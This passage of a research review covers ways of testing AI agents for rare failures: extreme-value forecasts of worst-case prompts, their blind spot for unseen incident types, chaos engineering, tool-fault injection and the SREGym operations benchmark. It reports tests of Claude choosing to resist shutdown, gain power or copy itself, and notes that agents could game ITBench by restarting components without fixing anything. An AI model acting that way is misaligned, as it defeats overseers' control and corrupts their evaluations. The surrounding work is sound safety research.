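None of these papers tests its estimator on an agent that works through many steps with real tools. Yang and colleagues wrote their paper with such agents in mind, but their longest texts had 50 tokens. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that extrapolation would work for any test with a pass or fail result, including one with many steps, but they haven't tried it. A first trial could use a failure common enough to count directly. If an agent destroys a backup in one run in 1,000, counting 100 such failures would take about 100,000 runs, or ten days on 100 copies of the test system. The count would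 show whether an estimate from fewer runs is close to the measured rate.

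## Forecasting the worst case from a small test: Anthropic's method and its blind spot

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) covers only one prompt. An agent in wide use will meet far more versions of each incident than anyone can test, and much of the risk may come from the few it handles worst. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed that testers can often predict the worst case among 100,000 prompts from the highest probabilities in a test of 1,000. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from the pattern in a few shallow measurements. That prediction would be wrong if a cold spring fed the lake from below, and the forecast can likewise be wrong if a rare type of incident doesn't follow the pattern in the test.

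### From ten high scores to a forecast

The tester starts with a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use and estimates each one's elicitation probability p, by repeated sampling or a faster method. The test doesn't need to produce any failures, because a prompt with a p of one in 1,000 is informative even though a single answer to it would almost certainly look fine.

Next, the tester converts each p to a score, using natural logarithms:

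score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −1.93 when p is 0.1% to −0.83 when p is 10% and 0.37 when p is 50%.

Let S(t) be the share of prompts that score above t. The method assumes that for high scores

log S(t) = a × t + b

The tester estimates S(t) by ranking the scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tester estimates that one in 1,000 prompts reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. Fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores gives a and b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

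Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) is 1/n. Putting this into the line gives −log n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose the fit gives a = −4 and b = −14.63. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and Q(n) is −1.93, so p is about 0.1%. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51 and Q(n) is −0.78, so p is about 11%.

| Number of prompts, n | Q(n) | p of the one-in-n prompt |
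|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.51 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.35 | 2% |
| 100,000 | −0.78 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.20 | 29% |

The tester can also choose a value of p and use the line to find what fraction of prompts exceed it. Here, about one prompt in 80,000 has a p above 10%.

Finally, the line gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. If the line holds for all the scores that matter, the average p in this example is about one in 94,000. A test that ran each of 1,000 prompts once would have a 99% chance of finding no failures, but 100,000 prompts in live use would have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

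### Why the scores might follow a line

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random values. By its central theorem, as the number of values grows, the distribution of the largest one, suitably rescaled, can settle into only one of three families, if it settles at all. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above t eventually shrinks by the same factor with each equal step in t, so its logarithm falls in a straight line.

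Jones and colleagues use an analogy with training to explain why these scores should belong to the Gumbel family. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law as training continues, and searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. In the example above, −log p follows a power law too, since every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides it by 1.78. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove that a particular model's scores will follow one.

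### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried to forecast misuse of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now obsolete. For each of 19 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, another model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the answer. In most of these tests, they calculated the exact probability of one particular answer, which takes much less compute than sampling.

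In the table below, the typical error is the factor by which an average forecast was too high or too low. The last column gives the same figure for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Prompts in the test | Prompts forecast | Typical error | With a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific dangerous answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 50 times | 240 times |
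| Chance of at least one such answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19 times | 330 times |
| Highest probability of any useful dangerous answer | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.5 times | not possible |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned action | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The probabilities varied by many orders of magnitude, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful. Anthropic reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all test sizes. For the worst of 10,000 prompts, the typical error fell from a factor of about 140 with a test of 100 prompts to a factor of 19 with a test of 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

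The third row comes closest to how a tester would use the method. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as dangerous if it contained a key term. The errors were small partly because the probabilities had to be large enough to show up in a few hundred samples. When p exceeded 50% for some prompt in the larger set but for none in the test, the forecast correctly predicted that it would exceed 50% 75% of the time.

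The last row is the closest the paper comes to an agent's behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for work in fields such as sales or medicine. With each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist a temporary shutdown required for an update.

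On average, the forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice missed by five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But a developer needs a forecast mainly when the test hasn't revealed the problem. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, the forecasts missed by 14 points and the bell curve by 18. Anthropic's summary includes only the first pair of figures. Jones and colleagues add that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations. Nearly all the situations an operational agent faces are open-ended.

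Anthropic's researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a testing budget on having a cheap model write many test prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. The forecasts correctly predicted which option would find the worse prompt in 63% of 223 cases. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

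Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, and always drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Angell and colleagues applied the same theory to 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using a random 30% of them to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request would have appeared in both groups, and the second group contained almost no new kinds of prompt.

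### Where the error comes from

Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked out what happens when it does. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecast error into four parts:

forecast − actual worst score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from chance in which prompts are drawn. The highest score in a test of 1,000 prompts counts as a one-in-1,000 score, but it might be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 score. With ten scores and the usual way of ranking them, these errors make the line rise too fast on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. When a test of 1,000 prompts is used to forecast the worst score among 100,000, the average forecast is as high as the worst score expected among about 460,000. In the first example, the average forecast score corresponds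 to a p of about 28% instead of 11%. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias, but the scatter remains because ten scores contain limited information.

The curvature term appears when the true scores bend away from the line. The forecast is too low if the worst scores climb faster than the line and too high if they level off. The remainder is small for many smooth distributions, but it can be as large as the rank term for some, including those with a firm upper limit.

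The occupancy term is the blind spot. It appears when the prompts include a rare group on which the model does much worse than on the rest, and the test happens to contain none of that group. If a share ε of prompts belongs to the group, the chance that it is absent from M test prompts but present among N later ones is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

This chance is high when the group is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear later. The occupancy term is then the gap between the worst score in the rare group and the worst score outside it. If the model handles the rare group well, the gap is zero.

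For an operational agent, such a group is an incident type missing from the test. With a missing mass of 15%, as in the earlier example, about 15,000 of the next 100,000 incidents would be of types not in the record, and the forecast would account for only the other 85,000. Only the types that the agent handles worse than its worst ordinary incident would make the forecast too low, but the record doesn't show how many of those there are.

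### A good fit and a bad forecast

At the invented company from the earlier table, about one incident in 10,500 is a lost database with corrupt backups, and the agent mishandles half of these. Suppose 500 such companies use the same agent, so it faces about 100,000 incidents a year. If testers draw 1,000 incidents at random from the companies' records and estimate p for each, there is a 91% chance that none is a lost database.

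If the ten highest scores lie on a line with a = −10 and b = −33.16, the one-in-1,000 incident has a p of about one in a million, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 incidents is about one in 6,000. The line also implies a 0.14% chance that the agent will mishandle at least one incident that year.

In fact, nine or ten of the 100,000 incidents will be lost databases. The true worst p is 50%, which is 3,000 times the forecast. The agent is 99% likely to mishandle at least one lost database, and at $50 million per mishandled case, the expected loss is about $240 million a year. The test results would not reveal the problem, because the line fits the ordinary incidents well.

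One lost database in the sample would have tilted the line enough to push the forecast above 99.9%. A single incident out of 1,000 could therefore change the method's prediction from near-perfect safety to near-certain failure.

Fitting the line to more than ten scores, or replacing it with a more flexible curve, may reduce the other terms, but Schwarzer and Niekum explain that neither change affects the occupancy term. Incidents that don't involve lost databases provide no information about those that do, unless the agent's behaviour on the two is related. Testers could draw more incidents, but by the rule of three they would need about 31,500 for a 95% chance of including a lost database. If they already know that databases get lost, staging such an incident would take far less effort.

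A test can also miss a type because the type didn't exist when the testers drew their sample. Schwarzer and Niekum treat this as an extreme case of the same problem, in which the type's share of the test population is zero, so the test is certain to miss it. They also prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures while their worst cases are as far apart as one likes. In the database example, for instance, removing the lost databases would change fewer than one in 10,000 incidents but cut the worst p from 50% to about one in 6,000.

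Forecasts can fail on real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, possibly because the WildChat messages came from many people with different aims, whereas Jones and colleagues' misuse prompts for each request mostly came from one template. Curvature may also have contributed.

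### Training a model to fail predictably

A forecaster can't see what the test lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, and repeat the process with a new split each time. If the rare group's scores lie far above the line, training can reduce the error by lowering those scores towards it.

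A model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment to a prompt's score that would make the model riskier on that prompt.

They tested it in two small settings, each with a rare group of inputs that the test set usually lacked. In the password game, a language model with 600 million parameters has a one-word secret and instructions never to reveal it. It receives prompts designed to extract the password, and it fails if the first word of its reply is the password. A few prompts contain text that a program optimised to break the model. In the gridworld, an agent has ten moves to cross an eight-by-eight board to a goal. Most boards have no traps, but a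 few are full of them. The score is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible.

The lower rows of this table show the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on passwords or boards new to the model. The correction adjusts the final forecast for errors made on the training sets.

| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts or boards in the rare group | 0.32% | 0.15% |
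| Size of test set and deployment set | 44 and 891 | 96 and 1,920 |
| Correction alone | under 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce failures | under 6 | 15 |
| Ordinary training plus correction | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold cut in the squared error makes the error itself about eight times smaller. In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but only forecastability training made the remaining risk much easier to predict. In the gridworld, forecastability training improved the forecast more than ordinary training did only after Schwarzer and Niekum added the correction.

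A model might also learn not to start with the password but still reveal it later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger, four-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

On the toxic messages, the first training runs ruined the model's replies. A gentler version, which kept the scores close to their original values, cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered normally. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

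The training sets in these experiments contained the rare group. The final tests used new passwords and boards but the same kinds of attack and trap. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test sets only from the mildest prompts and the deployment sets from the others, training still cut the squared error by a factor of about 59, but only because it included samples of the harsher prompts. They did not test any kind of prompt that was absent from training. The method could help an agent with a type of incident that is rare but recorded, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with one that nobody has thought of.

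### From passwords to operations

These settings are much simpler than a data centre. In the password game, a single calculation gives p exactly, and the gridworld agent can see the whole board. An operational agent may run commands for many minutes on a system it can only partly see, and often the only way to estimate its chance of failure is to run it repeatedly. Estimating p for 1,000 incidents from 1,000 runs each would take a million runs. At 14 minutes a run, that would take 97 days on 100 copies of the test system.

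Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on prompts that look safe, because only the ten highest scores affect the line. A first pass of 100 runs per incident would take about ten days, though it would usually find no failures for an incident whose p is 0.1%. Rough scores may be good enough for training. In one version of the gridworld experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum estimated each score from one to 16 attempts at the board, and training still reduced the squared error by a factor of 6.5 to 30.

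Choosing the incidents is harder. Forecasting from the line means assuming the test is a random sample of what the agent will face, but testers choose which incidents to stage. If they stage 1,000 incidents and forecast the worst of 100,000, the forecast applies only to 100,000 incidents chosen in the same way.

The method is easier to justify within a single type of incident. Testers could stage 1,000 versions of a lost database, varying the wording of the alert, the order of the log entries and the timing of the fault, and forecast the agent's worst performance over 100,000 versions. Angell and colleagues' rewordings are a small-scale example of this. The forecast could still miss a rare combination of conditions, but testers can easily generate more versions to check it.

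Operators can also estimate the size of the blind spot from the incident types they already know. They could remove every database incident from the test, fit the line to the rest, and compare the forecast with how the agent handles database incidents. They could then do the same for networks, certificates and so on. If the agent often does far worse on the removed type than the line predicts, operators have good reason to expect the same from types nobody has recorded.

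## From Netflix's chaos engineering to faults in an agent's own tools

Staging a hundred versions of an incident requires a safe way to break things. Netflix developed one for its live service. Its engineers disable or slow down parts of the service while customers are watching, and check that videos still play. This practice is called chaos engineering, and researchers now apply it to AI agents by breaking the tools the agents use to fetch information and run commands.

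### How Netflix breaks its own service

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how the practice began at Netflix with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Because any server could go down on any weekday, engineers learned to design services that survive the loss of one. About once a month, a larger exercise called Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects customers as if the region had gone down.

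Netflix's engineers change its code or settings hundreds of times a day, so a test result soon goes out of date. The company therefore automated its experiments. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain how one works, using the service that remembers where each viewer stopped a video. (Lorin Hochstein is the engineer who later warned about agents that botch repairs.)

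Netflix measures normal service by counting how many videos start each second, a number that rises and falls predictably over the day. The hypothesis is that videos will keep starting if the bookmark service fails, although viewers will lose their place. The platform picks 1% of users at random and makes every call to the bookmark service for them return an error. Another random 1% form a control group. Each group gets its own small set of servers, so the injected fault is the only planned difference between them.

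Several limits protect customers. Experiments run only from 9am to 5pm on weekdays, when engineers are at work, and concurrent experiments together can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region. The platform receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second and stops an experiment if the treated group does much worse than the control group. The engineers had to make this automatic stop less sensitive to errors because a single faulty device that kept retrying could trigger it.

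### What the experiments found and missed

Some experiments revealed badly chosen timeouts, the settings for how long a program waits for an answer. In one case, the platform delayed each call to another service by about 900 milliseconds. The delayed calls tied up all the threads (the workers that handle them), so the program rejected new calls and gave users a default response instead.

A made-up example shows why a small delay can do this. Suppose a program has ten threads and makes 50 calls a second, each taking 100 milliseconds, so that five threads are busy on average. If each call takes a full second, the ten threads can handle only ten calls a second, and the program rejects the other 40. With a timeout of 150 milliseconds, slow calls would end soon enough for the threads to attempt all 50. Netflix fixed the real problem by shortening the timeout.

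But an experiment reveals only the problems that its injected fault can cause. In one experiment, the platform made a service return errors, and the rest of the system handled them. In a real incident at Netflix, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The service was unavailable in both cases, but the platform could inject only one kind of error at each point, and that error didn't match the one in the incident.

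A failure can also go unnoticed when normal service is measured by the total number of video starts. If a fault stops all videos on a television brand that 0.1% of customers own, the total falls by only 0.1%.

The platform's automatic planner also skips any experiment it classifies as unsafe, such as shutting down a service that has no backup. This is sensible on a live system, but it excludes the most harmful failures. Testers could stage those on a copy, but Basiri and colleagues argue that no copy fully reproduces the live system. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of chaos engineering, found that fewer sources discuss experiments on live systems than discuss defining normal service or forming a hypothesis.

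### Choosing faults by working backwards

Engineers can't test every combination of faults. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, estimate that there are about 2^100 possible combinations of faults for the request that opens the Netflix app. Random testing would rarely find a failure that occurs only when several particular faults happen at once, and experts who know where to look are scarce.

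Alvaro and colleagues used lineage-driven fault injection, which starts from a success and works back through everything that contributed to it. Suppose an app gets its list of films from a cache, a store of ready-made answers, and the tester disables the cache. If the app still works, the record of that request shows what supplied the list instead, perhaps a list builder that depends on a group service. Since the app can get the list from either the cache or the list builder, only a combination of faults that blocks both can stop it. The next tests therefore disable the cache with the list builder, and then the cache with the group service. The tester would learn nothing from disabling the list builder alone, because the cache would still supply the list.

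Each experiment either finds a bug or reveals another route, which rules out more combinations. For the request that opens the app, the method covered the possibilities in just under 200 experiments. It found 11 new critical failures, several of which required more than one fault.

It still chooses only among faults the platform can inject, so it could not have found the missing directory entries. It also doesn't rank combinations by likelihood, which Alvaro and colleagues left for later work. *FastFI* (2026) adds that a result for one request may not hold for another that calls the same service, because callers handle the same error differently.

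The method could help test how an agent diagnoses problems. If an agent can recognise a full disk from either the logs or a disk measurement, the tester has to hide both to see what the agent does without evidence. However, an agent may act differently the next time, so one success wouldn't rule out a combination of faults the way it does for ordinary software.

### When the agent's own tools fail

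In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon argue that testers needn't imitate every possible cause of failure, because a fault in one program reaches its callers only as an error, a corrupted response or a delay. They suggest that injecting delays alone would expose most of the bugs in how programs handle faults, since simple tests of each program can cover errors and corrupted responses.

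That argument is weaker for an agent. Ordinary code can reject a response in the wrong format, but an agent reads the response and decides what it means. If a monitoring tool returns yesterday's measurements, the agent may conclude that the system is healthy. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five agent configurations on 12 types of fault. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of the ten tests for each type of fault in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each type that affected data quality.

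A similar problem affects agents that pass messages to each other. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into these messages and found that 20.7% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. When the fault removed part of a message, the figure was 76.2%. The receiving agent had a readable message and no sign that anything was missing.

### Faults drawn from 1,774 repositories

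In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) started from public bug reports to choose faults less arbitrarily. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and proposed changes from 1,774 public code repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted the discussions by the type and duration of the failure, and two researchers checked a sample of 117 by hand.

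Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and its tools. It can pass responses through unchanged or inject faults in the proportions found in the reports.

| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A result with about a third of its words replaced | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, because the call never returns | 8.2% |
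| Invalid output | A result of the wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The normal result, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A result with small changes to about 8% of its words | 1.4% |

A permanent fault affects every call until someone fixes it. A transient fault affects one call and then clears, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. In the profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient.

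Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which are now far behind the best models. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, the software that passes information between a model and its tools. The agents attempted 25 tasks, such as converting units or looking up national parks, three times each. When the tools had faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The agents still finished about 93% of runs, compared with 98% without faults, so an operator who checked only whether they finished would have missed most of the decline.

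The fall in the score doesn't measure how well the agents reacted. In most runs, a single permanent fault affected every tool from the first call, so agents often couldn't get the information they needed. One agent correctly reported that it couldn't use the map search and offered to try another approach, but scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool, and the language model that graded the answers gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

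An oracle for operational agents would need almost the opposite standard. An agent that can't read the logs should say so and page an engineer, because guessing their contents from memory could lead it to start a harmful repair.

### Did the larger model cope better?

The paper is subtitled "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". When there were faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one finished 95.6%. But the larger model finished slightly fewer runs even without faults, and its answers scored higher when it did finish. If unfinished runs count as zero, the scores with faults average about 3.35 for the larger model and 3.12 for the smaller one.

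Iannillo and colleagues also compared the share of its fault-free score that each model kept when faults were introduced. They found no measurable difference, but the 95% interval ran from 39 percentage points in the smaller model's favour to 37 in the larger model's. The two models had also scored about the same without faults, so they differed more in size than in ability. The result gives no reason to assume that a larger model will handle tool faults better, but it doesn't rule out that a much more capable one would.

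The framework may matter more than the model. Of the three frameworks, LangChain lost the least performance under faults. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, partly because another framework made more tool calls and so encountered several times as many faults.

Zhou and colleagues found a clearer difference in their teams of agents. Reorganising a team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing its language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. Reorganising helped mainly when it gave agents a second route to the information they needed. An operator could provide such a route by letting an agent read measurements from a second monitoring system.

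### Knowing when to try again

An agent that gets an error has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it or stop. Iannillo and colleagues read some runs closely and concluded that agents treat every failure as temporary. In one run, the agent noted that it might never get access to its tools, but kept trying until it ran out of turns. In their overall counts, however, agents in two of the three frameworks gave up on their tools more often than they retried.

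Other models retry too little. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave six open models an error that a second attempt would probably have fixed. Five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. Adding a note that explained the type of error and what to do about it raised success by 10.5 to 14.2 percentage points on one test of explicit errors. The note made no measurable difference on another test that included silently corrupted data, where the software often has no error to explain.

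MCP-Injector provides little evidence about temporary faults, because only nine of its 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested temporary faults and used a more demanding measure of success. It combines repeated runs of a task with reworded instructions and different rates of tool faults, and an agent gets credit only if every repeat succeeds. To judge success, it checks the final state of the system, such as whether the right flight has a confirmed booking, instead of asking a language model to grade an answer.

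Gupta reports that rate limits, which temporarily block a user who makes too many requests, did the most harm, but chance could easily explain the difference. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75%) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.75%). The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also obsolete.

Faults can also affect the connection between an agent and its language model. AgentChaos, a study from August 2026, injected faults there. Woo and colleagues report that the share of tasks agents solved on the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points in the study. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers is exposed to these faults even if all its tools work.

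### A retry that deletes the last backup

An agent can do harm by repeating a repair, though repeating a request for information is usually safe. Suppose a disk is nearly full and holds two backups, from Monday and Tuesday. An agent sends the command "delete the oldest backup". The server deletes Monday's, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent gets a timeout, treats this as a failure and sends the command again. Tuesday's backup is now the oldest, so the server deletes that too and reports success. To the agent, this looks like one failed deletion followed by one successful one, but both backups are gone.

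If the command had been "delete Monday's backup", the second attempt would have found nothing to delete. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Software can also make an action safe to repeat by giving the request a unique number. The server then recognises a second request with that number as a copy and doesn't carry it out.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested such safeguards by losing or delaying replies after an action had taken effect. The table gives the results for 50 lost replies, which were the same as those for 50 delayed ones.

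| Action | Trials | Action took effect more than once, simple systems | With all safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an alert to a list | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Create or update a ticket | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Change a case's status, if it still has the expected one | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Updating a ticket twice may leave it looking the same, but the second update can erase a change that someone else made in between. Repeating the last action was safe even in the simple systems because the first attempt changed the status, so the second no longer met the condition.

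In a separate test with crashes and repeated requests, the simple systems repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, and the full system did so in none. These rates depend on the mix of actions. If every action had added an alert, the simple systems would probably have repeated all of them.

An agent can avoid duplicating an action without knowing whether the original took effect. When Xu turned off the step that checks this with the server, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome remained uncertain in all 100 crash trials where the action had taken effect. The agent then doesn't know whether Monday's backup still exists, so it can't choose its next step safely. The full system could determine whether an action had taken effect, but it ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu stopped it from saving its own records.

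Xu recorded the language models' responses in advance and replayed them, so the test measured the software that carries out commands, not the models' judgement. A model responding live might have listed the backups before trying again. The thousands of trials were also much less varied than one might expect, because the 96 recorded responses came from only 24 cases.

Lost replies can matter even when they are rare. If an agent sends 20 state-changing commands per incident and one reply in 1,000 is lost, about 2% of incidents will leave the outcome of a command unknown. The invented company with 210 incidents a year would have about four such incidents.

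### A stress test, not a certificate

Iannillo and colleagues say that their profile is "a stress test rather than a certification instrument". Public bug reports over-represent persistent, reproducible faults, because few people file a report when a call fails once and works on the second attempt. They note that the profile's shape fits a study of software faults from 18 space missions, but 61.4% of the faults in that study were consistently reproducible, while 91.3% of those in the profile were permanent. At Netflix, Basiri and colleagues found that many failures were temporary or confined to a single server, so retrying on another server often solved them.

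The mix of permanent and temporary faults in a test can decide which agent looks better. Suppose one agent always retries and another always stops and pages an engineer. If 91% of faults are permanent, the agent that stops is usually right. But if 80% of faults clear within seconds, most of its pages are unnecessary, and retrying is usually right. A company with the second mix of faults could therefore choose the wrong agent if it relied on a certificate based on the first.

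The profile also gives the proportions of different faults but not how often tools fail. Operators can measure that rate, because agents call tools far more often than incidents occur. If the invented company's agent makes 50 calls per incident and 1% of them fail, its logs will contain about 105 tool faults after a year. That is enough to build a rough profile of the common faults to replace one based on public reports.

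The logs will contain very few tool faults from the worst incidents. A network failure that takes down a database may also cut off the agent's access to logs and delay its commands. Netflix's platform couldn't test this kind of shared failure on live customers, but testers could stage it on a copy of the system by injecting one fault into the copy and another into the agent's tools at the same time.

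## SREGym: operations agents on familiar and unfamiliar failures

Tests with broken tools cover only part of an agent's work. SREGym, a test suite from May 2026, covers the whole job by breaking a working application and having the agent find the cause and repair it. Clark and colleagues found that agents did much worse on kinds of failure that older test suites didn't contain. But these failures were also harder, and there were only 13 of them, so the gap isn't clear evidence that agents struggle with unfamiliar incidents.

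### Breaking a working application

SREGym is named after site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. Each test uses Kubernetes, software that spreads an application's parts over a group of machines and restarts them when they crash. The applications include a hotel-booking site, a social network and a train-ticket service, all with simulated users. The agent can read measurements, logs and the path of each request, and run commands that inspect or change the system.

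SREGym has 47 basic faults, ranging from a wrong port number to a failing disk. Not every fault fits every service, but 3,623 pairs of a fault and a component are workable. The suite's 90 problems use about 2.5% of them.

Clark and colleagues ran every problem both with and without noise. Noise here means brief, low-impact disturbances, such as a crash that Kubernetes repairs by itself. In the noisy runs, SREGym added two random kinds of disturbance every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. An agent could therefore see a real symptom that was unrelated to the incident.

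Older suites test less of the process. AIOpsLab scores detection, location, root cause analysis and repair as four separate tasks. Cloud-OpsBench gives the agent a fixed snapshot of a broken system, which makes results easier to repeat, but the agent can't try a command and see its effect. IBM's ITBench uses a live system, but its setup scripts make it hard to coordinate the timing of several faults. Some of SREGym's creators also worked on AIOpsLab and ITBench, so they are largely criticizing their own earlier work.

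### Two oracles

An agent first submits a written diagnosis, then later reports that its repair is finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the diagnosis with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three ask whether the agent found the right component, three whether it identified what went wrong there, and three whether it correctly judged the extent of the damage. A diagnosis needs seven points to pass, so an agent that earns none for identifying what went wrong fails even if it gets everything else right.

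Sonnet's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, compared with 85 and 88 for two other models. Two of the four agents tested also ran on Sonnet. It might favour its own style of explanation, but an error rate of about 5% can't explain gaps of 40 percentage points.

A program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the service works again, for example by measuring the share of customers' requests that succeed. Checking only whether the alert has cleared would be too lenient, because in eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems an agent could clear it by repeatedly restarting components, without fixing anything. Clark and colleagues count a run as an end-to-end success only if both the diagnosis and the repair are correct.

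### A retry storm that outlasts its trigger

A metastable failure continues after the event that triggered it has ended. To create one, SREGym sets the hotel site's programs to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. It then sends the site 3,000 requests a second, which is about as many as it can handle. Finally, it gives the processors a short burst of extra work. Calls start to time out, the programs retry them, and the retries keep the site overloaded after the burst ends.

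An example with made-up capacities shows why the site doesn't recover. Suppose it can answer 5,000 calls a second, in order of arrival, and the burst cuts this to 2,000. If 3,000 calls arrive each second, the queue grows by 1,000 calls a second. After a tenth of a second, 100 calls are waiting, and a new call must wait 50 milliseconds, which is the limit. From then on, callers give up before their answers arrive and try again, up to 31 attempts in all.

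| Moment | New requests per second | Attempts per second | Capacity per second (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| During the burst | 3,000 | rising towards 93,000 | 2,000 |
| After the burst | 3,000 | about 93,000 | 5,000 |
| After a restart empties the queue | 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

After the burst, the site works at full capacity, but nearly every answer arrives too late for the program that requested it. The site would recover by itself only if new requests fell below about 160 a second. A restart discards the waiting requests and ends the retry storm, but another burst would start it again unless someone also changes the retry setting.

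The metastable problems in SREGym pair a fault like this with a limit on processing power or memory. The limit produces no error message, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. The agents reliably found the fault, but none recognised that it was interacting with the limit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, once found the limit but then dismissed the fault as a side effect.

In a related problem, a bad setting made programs stop too often to clear out unused memory. One agent noticed an unexplained delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that someone had artificially delayed network traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. The agent never looked at the memory setting and proposed removing a network rule that did not exist.

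### The drop on new failures

Of the 90 problems, 34 come directly from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 use similar faults in other applications or components. The remaining 13 involve faults or combinations that appear only in SREGym. Each agent tried each problem three times in each condition. Stratus is a specialised operations agent that some of SREGym's creators built. Claude Code, from Anthropic, is a general coding agent like Codex.

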